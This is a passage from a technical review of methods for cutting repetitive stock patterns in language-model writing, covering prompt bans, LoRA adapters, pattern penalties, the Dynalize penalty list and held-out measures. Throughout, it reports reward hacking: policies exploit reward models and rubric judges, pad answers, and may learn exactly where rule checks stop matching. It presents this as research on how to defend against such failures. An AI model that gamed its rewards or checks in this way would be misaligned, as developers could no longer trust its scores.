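| No ban | 7.0% | 0.3% | 7.3% |
| 20 names banned | 0.2% | 1.4% | 1.6% |

Matches on other names rose roughly fivefold. Gemma 3 27B, for example, called 44 characters Hemlock. But total matches fell by more than three-quarters, and the new names replaced only about a sixth of the repetition that the ban removed. Mozo Quesada and colleagues conclude that a fixed list merely moves the repetition to new names, but their figures suggest that only a small part of it moves.

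Told to avoid familiar names, the models also invented strange ones, a problem that a repetition count would not detect. In the English stories, the share of characters with a first name found in US records fell from 52% to 20%, and in the German ones the corresponding share fell from 43% to 9%. Llama 3.3 70B seldom names its characters, but under the ban it began naming them and called 78 of them Zorvath, and its repetition nearly tripled.

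These bans were instructions in a prompt, which may not have the same effects as training. In the same study, a version of Gemma trained with FTPO avoided its listed names, but new ones became common. The training also halved the concentration of repeated sentence openings in English, but the model's dominant Spanish opening was as common as before, presumably because the training list came from English stories. In a related experiment, Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model on the habits their counsellor had exploited, and the next policy developed mostly different habits.

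A list may not be the best tool for reducing this kind of repetition. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had each model write a story with blanks for the names and propose five sets of names, with a probability for each. They then drew one set at random. This reduced the chance of a match by 89% without banning any names.

### Suppressing a single construction

With only one pattern to remove, a developer may not need a long list or any training. Boggia asked three sizes of Claude for Italian texts and then repeated the requests with one added line, which told the model to write affirmatively and avoid "not X but Y" and its variants. Each figure below is a rate per 10,000 words from 12 texts:

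| Genre | Without the line | With the line | Approximate human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oratory | 39.6 | 10.9 | 14 |
| Argumentative essay | 56.9 | 17.2 | 12 |
| Promotional text | 32.3 | 16.8 | not measured |

The drops in oratory and argument are statistically significant, but the drop in promotional text is not (p = 0.43). The wording of the instruction probably matters. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that a general request to avoid clichéd names did not reduce repetition, while Boggia's line named the constructions to avoid.

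The instruction brought the models back to roughly the human rate, as Boggia says, but only on average, and no single model was close to that rate. The two larger models stopped using the construction, while the smallest, Haiku, roughly halved its use. If all three wrote about the same amount, Haiku must still have used it about 33 times per 10,000 words in oratory, more than twice the human rate.

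For finer control, Boggia trained a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small add-on that leaves the original model untouched. For a weight matrix W in the model, the adapter adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A:

W_new = W + α × BA

Training changes only B and A. Afterwards the user can choose the strength α, where 0 switches the adapter off and 1 applies it in full.

Boggia first used DPO to train an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 570 pairs of responses with the same meaning, one with the emphatic correction and one without. The adapter learned to rank the pairs, but the model's use of the construction on new prompts rose from 60.3 to 68.9 per 10,000 words. DPO had at least reduced the listed patterns for Paech and colleagues. Their examples marked the exact token where each pattern began, and their settings allowed up to 12,000 examples.

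The next attempt used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example responses. After training on 797 plain responses, the rate fell from 75.4 to 1.7, well below the human rate. Boggia then varied the adapter's strength to see whether a weaker setting would restore the human rate:

| Strength α | Argument | Oratory | Promotional text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.3 | 64.5 | 68.5 |
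| 0.25 | 38.2 | 33.3 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 37.5 | 0 | 32.7 |
| 0.75 | 12.3 | 0 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

At an adapter strength of 0.75, arguments contained the construction 12.3 times per 10,000 words, close to the human rate of 12. Oratory crossed its human rate between 0.25 and 0.5, so a single setting would not suit both genres. In promotional text, a weak adapter made the construction more frequent.

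The close match for argument is partly luck. Each figure comes from two prompts with six responses each, and the human rate for argument comes from one eighteenth-century author, Cesare Beccaria. The program also makes many false matches in human text, so equal match rates don't mean equal numbers of real corrections.

Boggia did not test whether the model picked up other habits in place of this construction. The evaluation counted only the construction itself, so a model that switched from the Italian for "not a course but a journey" to the Italian for "more than a course, a journey" would get a perfect result. The outputs seemed coherent on inspection, but the evaluation did not measure whether their meaning had changed.

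Developers can also build some tolerance into a training penalty. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains a model to describe images and lowers its reward for matches to a fixed list of hedges, such as "X or Y" for a detail in the picture. The first match in every 90 words is not penalized, so a 180-word description can contain two hedges without losing reward. This allowance is meant to discourage constant hedging while leaving room for real uncertainty.

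### A length penalty that changed the grammar

A penalty can also affect parts of the writing that nobody meant to change. Clark and colleagues tested this with a penalty on length, which is an even simpler surface feature than a list of phrases. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, structured descriptions of events and asked for one sentence about each. Most of the events had a longer and a shorter wording, such as "knew that the answer was wrong" and "knew the answer was wrong". The reward was:

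R = c × f − λ × (number of tokens)

Here c is 1 if the sentence describes the event correctly and 0 if not, f is 1 if the format is correct and 0 if not, and λ is the penalty per token. The largest penalty was 0.1, compared with 1 point for a correct answer. Even this small penalty could affect training, because the researchers used GRPO, which compares 16 responses to the same prompt. Once all 16 are correct, length alone determines which responses training makes more likely.

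In half of the runs, a KL term held the policy near the original model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities, π, have moved from the original ones, π_ref:

KL = average of ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the responses y that the policy writes

It is zero if the two models are identical, and it grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the original model rarely wrote. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. For two correct sentences that differ by Δ tokens, Clark and colleagues derive where this balance ends up:

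ln(π(short) / π(long)) = ln(π_ref(short) / π_ref(long)) + λΔ/β

Their β was 0.04. With a penalty of 0.01 and a saving of one token, the last term is 0.25, which multiplies the odds of the shorter sentence by 1.28. A model that had used both versions equally would now use the shorter one 56% of the time, or 92% with a penalty of 0.1. If β is zero, only the length of training limits the shift.

With the KL term, the policy's preference for short versions grew gradually as the penalty increased. Without it, even the smallest penalty led the policy to omit an optional "that" in more than 98% of its correct sentences. People vary this choice with context, and tend to keep "that" when the words after it are hard to predict, for example. The policy trained without the KL term almost never kept it.

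With neither a length penalty nor a KL term, the final preference for the shorter version ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the random seed. Training can therefore produce a strong habit that the reward never favoured. A developer who sees a pattern become much more common in one training run should repeat the run with another seed before concluding that the reward caused it.

Clark and colleagues looked for effects beyond the constructions they had trained. The policy began to drop "that" after "sure" and "so", and without the KL term it also came to prefer "the old house's roof" to "the roof of the old house". It did not become more likely to shorten "in order to" or to replace passive sentences with active ones. The researchers tested only six constructions, all picked in advance, so they could not have found a habit that nobody expected.

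The same formula gives a rough guide to the size of a pattern penalty. Suppose two responses earn the same reward, except that one loses 0.5 points, the amount Baldo and colleagues subtract, for containing a listed phrase. With a β of 0.04, training would eventually multiply the odds of the response without the phrase by e^12.5, or about 270,000, effectively banning the phrase. To reduce a phrase to the human rate, the penalty should be about β times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the model's rate to the human rate. If a model uses a phrase 6.3 times as often as people do, the penalty should be 0.04 × ln 6.3, or about 0.07. Training may stop well before the phrase reaches the predicted rate, so a developer would still have to measure the rate and adjust the penalty.

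## Can the list be updated while the model trains?

A developer who finalizes a list before training has to guess which habits the reward will encourage, and these can be hard to predict. When Baldo and colleagues trained a policy to write good short stories, with a reward model as the only source of reward, it put the word "galactic" in almost all of them. Their method, Dynalize, uses a second language model to look for such habits during training and write a penalty for each one it finds.

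Other researchers had already changed the scoring criteria during training. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai et al., 2025) trained a research assistant on criteria that a model extended at every step, including negative ones for tricks such as copying sources word for word. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) had a model compare the current policy's answers with those of an earlier version and turn the differences into new criteria. Both methods measure quality with separate criteria for each prompt. Dynalize measures quality with the reward model, keeps one list for all prompts, and uses the list only to subtract points.

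### How Dynalize builds its list

Every five training steps, a large model called the proposer (GLM 5.2) receives 32 rollouts from the previous step, two from each of 16 prompts. It also receives their reward-model scores, labels for whether each rollout scored above or below its prompt's mean, and the penalties already in force. It is told to look for flaws in the higher-scoring rollouts, since training already discourages whatever the lower-scoring ones do. Each proposal must have a short title and a one- or two-sentence description, and cite rollouts from at least two prompts.

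A separate model call then compares the proposal with the current list and rejects it if the list already describes the same behaviour. Each round adds at most one penalty. In about 40 rounds, the counselling run added 20 different penalties and the story run added 15.

The judge, a smaller model called Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, checks every rollout against the whole list in one call. A penalty stays on the list until a step in which none of the sampled rollouts triggers it. Training continues while the proposer works, and the new list takes effect with the next batch.

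A penalty can be removed too early. A penalty for excessive length in stories was added to the list at step 25, later removed, and had to be added back at step 45.

### A pair of replies that changes places

The reward for each rollout is:

r = r_RM − 0.5 × (number of penalties triggered)

Here r_RM is the reward model's score. In one test conversation, the counsellor asks what has helped with stress before, and the client says that all they can do is pray. The policy trained on the reward model alone opens with "Okay, I hear you", goes over the client's worries, and asks whether to talk about something else or keep going. The policy trained with Dynalize writes a shorter reply that asks what the client prays for.

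Suppose the reward model scores the long reply 1.4 and the short one 0.9, and the judge finds two penalties in the long reply, one for the filler opening and one for the menu of options. The scores are invented, but they show how the ranking can reverse:

| Reply | Reward-model score | Penalties | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 1.4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Short | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

A single penalty would have made the two rewards equal. A reply with more penalties than another still gets the higher reward only if the reward model scores it more than half a point higher for each extra penalty.

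The effect of a half-point penalty depends on how widely the reward model's scores vary for one prompt. The average score ended near 1 in counselling and near 12 in stories. This suggests that the two scales differ but doesn't prove it, since adding a constant to every score would change the average and leave the advantages unchanged. If scores for one prompt typically span one point in counselling and four in stories, the same penalty would reverse the ranking of far fewer pairs of stories. A developer should therefore check the spread of scores before choosing a penalty, instead of copying the 0.5.

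### Results in counselling and stories

All the runs started from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and lasted 200 steps. For counselling, the prompts came from 10,000 private conversations, and the reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. For stories, Baldo and colleagues used 12,414 public prompts and a public reward model from *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025). The best reward models in *LitBench* agree with people's choices between two stories 78% of the time.

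They tested the counsellor on MindEval, and the storyteller on EQ-Bench's creative writing benchmark, in which a model scores 96 stories on 22 criteria:

| Benchmark | Training reward | Best checkpoint | Last step | Reward-model score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindEval (1 to 6) | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| MindEval (1 to 6) | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| EQ-Bench stories (0 to 100) | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
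| EQ-Bench stories (0 to 100) | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

In both tasks, the policy with the higher reward-model score did worse on the benchmark. The penalties reduced the late decline but may not have stopped it, because the penalised runs also ended below their best checkpoints. Some of that drop could be noise, since the highest score among many checkpoints is partly due to chance.

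The final gap in counselling, 0.43 points, is large for this benchmark. *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 3.83, which is 0.40 points above the much smaller Gemma 3 12B at 3.43. Those tests used a different judge, so only the gaps can be compared, not the scores themselves.

The overall score averages five criteria, and the penalties helped one of them far more than the rest. In this table, "end" means the average over steps 150 to 200:

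| Criterion | Reward model alone, best checkpoint | Reward model alone, end | With penalties, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy | 3.66 | 3.54 | 3.73 |
| Ethics and professional conduct | 4.13 | 3.98 | 4.32 |
| Understanding and responding to the client | 3.60 | 3.37 | 3.72 |
| Relationship with the client | 3.76 | 3.51 | 3.79 |
| AI-specific communication | 3.29 | 2.52 | 3.66 |

Half of the penalised policy's lead at the end of training comes from one criterion, AI-specific communication. A judge lowers the score on this criterion for repeated phrases, excessive hedging and replies that seem to follow a template, which are much the same faults that the penalties target. On the other four criteria, the penalised policy leads the final unpenalised checkpoint by an average of 0.29, but leads the best unpenalised checkpoint by only 0.10. A developer who stopped training at that best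 checkpoint would get most of the clinical benefit without any penalties, but would need a trustworthy benchmark to identify the checkpoint.

The policy trained on the reward model alone also wrote longer replies, and the judge's instructions included guidelines on length. Some of the penalised policy's lead therefore probably comes from its shorter replies. Favouring shorter replies may be justified in counselling, since one of the psychologists who helped Pombal and colleagues complained of having to reread long replies to piece them together.

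### The scores come from models

GLM 5.2 proposed the penalties, simulated the patients and scored both benchmarks, so its preferences could influence both the training and the test. Baldo and colleagues had two other models score the same counselling conversations. The penalised policy still scored higher at the end, by 0.46 points with Kimi K3 as judge and 0.64 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so GLM's scoring doesn't explain the counselling result, although GLM still simulated the patients. The stories had no second judge.

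Pombal and colleagues compared their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with four psychologists. When ranking two counselling models that had talked to the same simulated patient, the judge agreed with individual psychologists 56% to 77% of the time, and the psychologists agreed with one another 53% to 76% of the time. The judge was therefore about as reliable as another psychologist, but agreement among psychologists is not a very exact standard. The test did not include GLM 5.2.

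A judge that is good at comparing model-written stories may be poor at comparing them with human-written ones. *StoryAlign* (2026) tested a common way of scoring stories. The method picked the better story 94% of the time when models had written both, but only 54% of the time when a person had written one. If GLM's scores behave similarly, they are adequate for comparing two policies but would not show whether penalties bring the stories closer to good human writing.

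Each row of the results table comes from a single run. The length-penalty experiments showed that a different random seed can change which habits a policy develops, so the exact gaps might not recur.

### What the proposer found

The penalties differ in what a checker needs to apply them. In the table below, lexical penalties concern particular words or punctuation, structural penalties concern how the parts of a response fit together, and substantive penalties require understanding the response's content.

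| Kind | Title of penalty | Task and step | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Conversational filler before question | Counselling, 47 | Openings such as "Nice." or "Okay, so" |
| Lexical | Em-dash interjection inflation | Counselling, 152 | Asides between dashes in nearly every clause |
| Lexical | Echoed prompt-line as refrain | Stories, 90 | Repeating a phrase from the prompt throughout |
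| Structural | Stacked multi-part questions | Counselling, 37 | "two or more distinct questions in a single turn" |
| Structural | Either/or option menu framing | Counselling, 97 | Asking the client to choose between labelled paths |
| Structural | Sentimental epilogue over-extension | Stories, 50 | Paragraphs of reflection after the story has ended |
| Substantive | Pre-emptive insight attribution | Counselling, 5 | Crediting clients with insights they haven't expressed |
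| Substantive | Antagonist or skeptic immediate conversion | Stories, 95 | An opponent who gives in after a short speech |
| Substantive | Climactic twist reveals hidden heroism | Stories, 135 | A harmful act that turns out to have saved lives |

Most of these would not appear in any phrase list. For example, one story penalty targets plots in which the hero builds a worldwide movement over several decades, so that the result "reads as a TED-talk outline rather than fiction". A regular expression could easily find others, such as replies that open with "Okay", using almost no compute.

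On 1,000 conversations kept out of training, the share of replies opening with "Okay" rose to about 60% when the policy was trained with the reward model alone. With Dynalize, the share rose in the same way until a penalty covering that opening was added to the list. Over 90% of the unpenalised policy's replies showed at least one of the 20 listed behaviours, and its average reply showed more than four, compared with fewer than two for the penalised policy. The penalties therefore changed the behaviours they targeted, but this count is not independent evidence of quality because it uses the same judge and list as the training.

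Habits also spread to the reasoning that the policy writes before its answer, which the reward model does not score. When the policy trained on stories with the reward model alone, the share of reasoning texts that named r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum where the prompts originated, rose from 1% to 59%. The story depends on the reasoning, so training can reinforce both. Developers read this reasoning to monitor the model, and they may learn less from it if it is repetitive. The judge used here reads only the final reply, so it would miss this change.

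The proposer had help finding some of these habits. Its instructions list length inflation, multiple questions, and formulaic openings and closings as typical examples, and several of the penalties describe these same faults. It also never tested whether a habit itself raised the reward model's score, for example by editing the habit out and scoring the reply again.

The check for duplicates missed some. Five of the 20 counselling penalties target explanations of why an exercise works or why a symptom matters. If all five were active, one such explanation could lower the score by 2.5 points instead of 0.5. Some of the later penalties soon left the list, but even two active at once would double the deduction.

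A client may also need an explanation. Under MindEval's guidelines, precise explanations that suit the client earn credit for clinical accuracy, and the penalised policy's final lead was smallest on that measure, at 0.19. The small lead may be a coincidence, but it's a good reason to have a psychologist review each penalty. Psychologists would probably approve some of the penalties. In the study by Pombal and colleagues, one psychologist objected when a model gave a severely depressed patient four options, because so many choices could be paralysing.

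### Conversations with several turns

In the main counselling runs, the policy wrote only one reply to a conversation from the dataset. The reward model was therefore never given a conversation in which the policy had opened every reply with "Okay", and might have scored the habit lower otherwise.

Baldo and colleagues tested this by having the policy write up to four replies per conversation, with another model playing the client. The reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far, and they averaged these scores to get the rollout's reward. The MindEval score still rose and then fell when they used the reward model alone. It stayed high with Dynalize, which found 13 penalties in this run, again including ones for stacked questions and menus of options.

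Here a rollout lost half a point for each listed behaviour, whether it appeared in one reply or in all four. Suppose opening with "Okay" raises a reply's score by 0.3. Using it once raises the four-reply average by 0.075, and using it in all four replies raises the average by 0.3, but the penalty is 0.5 either way. The policy scores highest by dropping the habit completely, and gains nothing by cutting it from four replies to one. To keep an occasional "Okay", a developer would need to penalise each use beyond some allowance.

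### Correcting the reward model instead

If a reward model favours bad habits, the developer could try to fix it with better training data. Dynalize supplies material for this by producing a list of habits and rollouts that show them. Baldo and colleagues paired high-scoring replies that triggered no penalties with replies to the same prompt that triggered at least one, and marked the clean reply as preferred. They added about 15,000 such pairs to the original set of about 30,000 examples and trained a new reward model.

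The new reward model's accuracy on test comparisons barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. The correction may still have worked, because ordinary comparisons may seldom depend on these habits. But the MindEval score of a policy trained on the new model again rose and then fell while its reward kept rising. Adding Dynalize again gave better results than using the new reward model alone.

Baldo and colleagues describe the penalties from this run as mostly different from the first set. Some are clearly new, such as one for replies like "Night.", which are so short that they seem dismissive, and one for brief, generic sign-offs. The new pairs may have taught the reward model to favour short replies too strongly. But at least six of the 15 penalties are for behaviours already on the first list: stacked questions, menus of options, restating the client's words and explaining the clinical rationale.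 The retraining seems to have left some old biases in place and allowed new ones to form.

One round is also a limited test of retraining. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds, each time collecting new preferences on the latest policy's responses. Reward hacking decreased each round, especially when they kept the data from all earlier rounds, though a little remained after the fourth. Their models were very small, and they used a larger reward model in place of human judges. Still, their results suggest that repeated retraining on new preferences could work better than a single correction. In the counselling experiment, the new preferences came from the penalty judge and the old reward model, not from psychologists.

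### When a habit can be caught

The proposer can write a penalty only for something the policy already does, and a rare habit may not appear in the 32 rollouts it reads. If a share q of all rollouts show the habit, independently of one another, the chance that a given prompt's two rollouts include it is p = 1 − (1 − q)². The proposer needs examples from at least two of the 16 prompts, which has the probability:

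1 − (1 − p)^16 − 16p(1 − p)^15

| Share of rollouts with the habit | Chance that one sample contains enough examples |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 5% | 47% |
| 10% | 84% |

At 1%, a sample would first contain enough examples after about 25 rounds on average, or 125 training steps, and the proposer might still overlook them. It could therefore miss a habit like OpenAI's goblins for most of a run. A program that counted every word in all 512 rollouts per step might detect the habit sooner.

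A penalty can also come too late, because it needs mixed groups, in which some responses show the habit and others don't. If 60% of responses show it, almost every group of 16 is mixed. At 90%, about 80% of groups are mixed, but at 99%, only about 15% are. By the time nearly every story contained "galactic", a penalty for the word would have had few mixed groups to act on. Updating the list every few steps makes it more likely that a penalty arrives while enough responses still lack the habit.

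Developers can also look for faults in the scoring before training begins. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair weak rubrics at that stage, which could complement penalties that respond to the policy's behavior during training.

Checking the rollouts takes much more compute than proposing penalties. A whole run needs about 40 calls to the proposer, plus the duplicate checks, but more than 100,000 calls to the judge, a model about as large as the policy.

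The experiments do not separate the effect of updating the list from the effect of having penalties. Baldo and colleagues compared Dynalize only with the reward model without penalties. They did not test a fixed list written beforehand, a simple length penalty, or the final list of 20 penalties applied from the first step. The differences between the lists from different runs suggest that a fixed list would miss some habits, but it could have included the recurring ones, such as stacked questions.

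All the evidence for Dynalize comes from one team and two tasks, with a policy that trained on only one kind of request at a time. Most of the team works at Sword Health, which also created MindEval. Outsiders can't repeat the counselling experiment exactly because its conversations are private. The story prompts and reward model are public, so the missing comparisons would be easier to run on the story task, preferably with several seeds and human readers.

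## Should the pattern score be part of the reward or kept out of it?

Using the pattern score as a penalty changes how the policy writes, but the developer then has to use other evidence to show that the writing has improved, as Baldo and colleagues did for their counsellor. If the score is kept out of the reward, it remains useful as evidence but doesn't change the policy's writing until somebody acts on it.

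### Adding a rule-based score to the reward

Tramel proposes combining slop-guard's score with a reward for completing the task. A policy can exploit a judging model by learning to produce what that model scores highly, such as confident answers. Tramel argues that this can't happen with fixed rules, because the policy can improve its score only "by actually avoiding the patterns".

Padding also raises slop-guard's score, because the score doesn't depend only on the number of matches. Suppose the reward is 1 for completing the task plus the slop-guard score divided by 100. Doubling a 500-word answer with empty sentences can raise its score from 28 to 53, and so its reward from 1.28 to 1.53. Once every rollout in a group completes the task, the slop-guard score alone determines which ones training makes more likely.

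Tramel raises the opposite problem, that a policy trained on this score alone would learn to write very short texts, which score 100. A task reward prevents this only if it fails answers that are too short to be useful.

Tramel also leaves open whether a policy would replace the listed patterns with unlisted ones. Anyone can read the rules, so they contain no hidden preference to exploit, but the policy could learn exactly where each rule stops matching. The rule for clipped verdicts has a six-word limit, so it would match "Useful, but incremental." but not the seven-word "Useful in practice, but still only incremental.", which is no better.

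The instructions for *noslop*, a set of writing rules for AI agents, warn that applying anti-slop rules too strictly produces a new kind of slop, full of numbers and clipped fragments. This is one developer's observation about prompting, so it is only weak evidence about the effects of training.

Developers can already find a ready-made reward of this kind on Prime Intellect's Environments Hub, where they share packages that contain a dataset, the code to run a model on it and the scoring rules. They can use the same package for training or evaluation, so they can choose whether the score is a penalty or a held-out measure. Tramel describes a package called antislop, which uses word lists similar to slop-guard's and gives a whole-number score from 0 to 15 in three-point buckets. It doesn't adjust for length or increase the penalty when a pattern is repeated.

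Without an adjustment for length, antislop probably favours short texts, since cutting a passage can remove matches but rarely adds any. Its coarse scale also produces many ties, and when all the rollouts in a group tie, the group gives the policy no training signal about style.

Tramel expects slop-guard's continuous score to give training a more detailed signal. But the original GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A group with scores from 90 to 92 would therefore affect the policy about as much as one with scores from 40 to 60, although no reader would notice a two-point difference.

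Tramel does not report a training run with either scorer, and there seem to be no published training results for slop-guard's score or the antislop environment. Developers may have trained with either one privately.

### When the checks are accurate but the list is incomplete

Tramel's argument mainly concerns mistakes by the judge. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated these mistakes from faults in the rubric criteria. They trained a small Qwen model to answer medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. One model judged the answers during training, and a panel of three stronger models graded them for evaluation only.

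Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria newly counted as met by the training judge were rejected by all three panel members. With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. The policy was increasingly getting credit for criteria it had not met, for example by satisfying only half of a two-part criterion. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

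A regular expression avoids this kind of failure because it matches every sentence that fits its pattern. But accurate checking did not stop training from making answers worse in ways the rubrics missed. When Mahmoud and colleagues gave a panel of three models the rubrics, it preferred the policy trained with the stronger judge to the original model on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without the rubrics, the panel preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

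The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% went to criteria that checked whether claims were true or whether the answer omitted material it should not contain. The policy could therefore raise its reward by adding material, and its answers grew longer and contained more false claims. This analysis shows a correlation but does not prove the cause.

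The result supports arguments both for including the pattern score in the reward and for keeping it out. A reward earned mostly by adding content needs something to counter padding. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest testing added negative criteria, and a pattern penalty could be one. But a pattern library is itself incomplete, and a policy could satisfy every rule in it with an answer that is vague and wrong.

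### A repetition score outside the reward

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 13 criteria for good fiction, then measured how much its stories repeated the same sequences of words, which none of the criteria explicitly covered.

The policy was a version of Qwen3-4B, and an unchanged copy of the original model was the judge. For each prompt, the policy wrote eight stories, and the judge compared them in pairs on one criterion at a time. A story's reward for that criterion was the share of the other seven that it beat:

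reward on a criterion = number of stories beaten / 7

Training began with one criterion, whether the story followed the prompt. Every 100 steps another was added, from plot and character through to originality. From the second criterion onwards, the newest one had half the weight:

total reward = ½ × (reward on the newest criterion) + ½ × (average reward on the older ones)

A story that beat six of the other seven on the newest criterion and averaged 0.5 on the older ones would earn 0.43 + 0.25 = 0.68.

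The interval of 100 steps came from a test in which Motwani and colleagues trained models on a single criterion for 200 steps. The models kept improving on that criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked around step 100 and then fell. A pattern penalty might also do more harm the longer it is the main target, though the researchers did not test one.

A held-out measure is essential when the reward comes from comparing stories in pairs. Each comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average reward in a group is always 0.5, whether the stories are getting better or worse.

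Motwani and colleagues calculated the repetition score with Paech's slop-score software. They compared the new method with training on a fixed rubric, in which the judge gave each story an absolute score. The win rates below come from FictionBench, where GPT-5.2 compared each trained model's stories with the original model's:

| Model | Repetition score (lower is better) | Win rate against the original |
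|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-4B | 11.51 | – |
| Fixed rubric | 13.58 | 57.5% |
| Staged criteria, pairwise rewards | 7.52 | 73.9% |

Repetition rose by 18% with the fixed rubric and fell by 35% with the staged criteria. No term in the reward counted repeated phrases, so training did not directly push this score down. Some criteria may have done so indirectly, since a judge asked about originality could mark down stock wording. Even so, the drop is better evidence that the writing changed than it would be if training had penalised repetition.

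Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, one from the new model and one from the original, and chose the new model's story 70.5% of the time. They did not read stories from the model trained on the fixed rubric.

In the table, that model's stories repeated more than the original's, yet GPT-5.2 slightly preferred them. The judge may have overlooked the repetition, or the stories may have improved in other ways that outweighed it. The repetition score doesn't show which, because it measures only one habit, not overall quality. It also wouldn't detect the stray non-English fragments that training on the fixed rubric introduced into some stories.

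Each model has only one published repetition score, measured after training, so the scores don't show when repetition began to rise or whether it could have served as an early warning. The two trained models also differed in both the staging of the criteria and the use of pairwise comparisons, and there is no repetition score for either change alone.

### Dropping some criteria at each step

Using only part of a fixed list at a time is a less resource-intensive way to keep a policy from exploiting it. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed a random selection of criteria at every training step. It scored all 16 rollouts for a prompt on the same remaining criteria to keep the comparison within the group fair. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge not used in training graded the policy on a separate benchmark.

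With all the criteria in use, the stronger judge's score for the largest science model peaked at 67.5%, then averaged 50.4% over steps 400 to 600. With about half of the criteria dropped at each step, the score peaked at 69.8% and averaged 57.4% over those later steps. On medical questions, the gain in the late average was only 2 points, and dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none.

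Dropout therefore slowed the decline but did not stop it. The peaks with and without dropout were close in both domains, so a developer could have got most of the benefit by stopping training in time. Nearly all of these results come from single runs.

The evidence for fiction is mixed. When Motwani and colleagues tried dropout with their fixed rubric, the win rate against the original model rose from 57.5% to 65.7% on FictionBench but fell from 61.1% to 55.4% on another writing benchmark. GPT-5.2 judged both comparisons.

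Overlapping criteria weaken the method. If r criteria target the same behaviour and each is dropped separately with probability f, the chance that all of them are dropped is f^r. With f at 0.5, two overlapping criteria are both dropped only 25% of the time. The counselling list in the previous section had five penalties for similar explanations, and all five would be dropped only 3% of the time. Yang and colleagues also tried grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping each group as a whole, which improved the late scores by between 0.8 and 2.8 points over dropping criteria separately.

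Dropout leaves no part of the rubric held out, because a criterion that is absent at one step returns at another and training eventually uses all of them. Yang and colleagues could detect the decline only because they had a separate judge and a benchmark that shared no criteria with the training rubrics.

### Four designs on one training run

An invented example shows what each design would do. A developer is training a policy to write travel articles with a reward model that happens to favour several stock phrases. The developer's library has 40 patterns, divided into two halves of 20. For one prompt, the policy writes four articles:

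| Article | Reward-model score | Matches in first half | Matches in second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1.6 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The developer could use the library in four ways:

- **Penalty:** subtract 0.3 for every match.
- **Rejection threshold:** give a reward of 0 to any article with more than two matches.
- **Held-out measure:** record the matches but train on the reward-model score alone.
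- **Split library:** subtract 0.3 for each match in the first half and only record those in the second.

These are the resulting advantages, each article's reward minus the group's mean:

| Article | Penalty | Threshold | Held out | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.10 | −1.00 | +0.50 | +0.05 |
| B | +0.10 | +0.60 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| C | +0.20 | +0.40 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| D | −0.20 | 0.00 | −0.50 | −0.35 |

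The penalty favours C, the better of the two articles with no matches. Penalising matches is the most direct way to reduce the listed patterns, but a large penalty can make a useful construction much rarer than it is in human writing.

The threshold favours B, because a single match carries no penalty. That tolerance suits constructions that good writers use occasionally. Tramel's program already has an option that fails any text below a chosen score. A threshold also stops a policy from making up for a serious fault with high scores elsewhere. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that when a reward adds up weighted criteria, a response can miss a critical one and recover the loss by meeting easier ones. If the penalty in the example were 0.1 instead of 0.3, A would still have the highest reward despite its three matches, whereas the threshold would reject A however well it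 scored otherwise.

A threshold works badly when most articles fail it, because the policy learns nothing from a group in which every article fails. It also doesn't reward improvement beyond the limit, so many articles may end up just inside it. The number that pass is then no better evidence of quality than a penalised pattern count.

If the pattern score is kept out of the reward, training makes A more likely, including its stock phrases. If the pattern count rises over the next few hundred steps, the developer can look for the cause or stop training. In the medical run that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the weak judge, the score on a separate benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. They also found a signal that needs no outside judge. It compares the probability the policy gives the same answers with and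 without the rubric in its prompt, and in every run it peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's score did.

Held-out measures become less useful when developers use them to choose between models. If ten runs differ only by chance and the developer releases the one with the fewest matches, its count will be about 1.5 standard deviations below the average, even though its writing is no better. A new sample of prompts gives a fairer count for the chosen model, but if the developer keeps adjusting the reward until the count falls, the patterns become a training target even though they aren't part of the reward.

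The split library is a proposal that neither Yang and colleagues nor Motwani and colleagues tested. It is meant to correct some habits while keeping evidence about others. To interpret the result, the developer also needs a run with no penalties. Suppose that in such a run each half of the library ends at 6 matches per 1,000 words. With penalties on the first half, there are three main possibilities:

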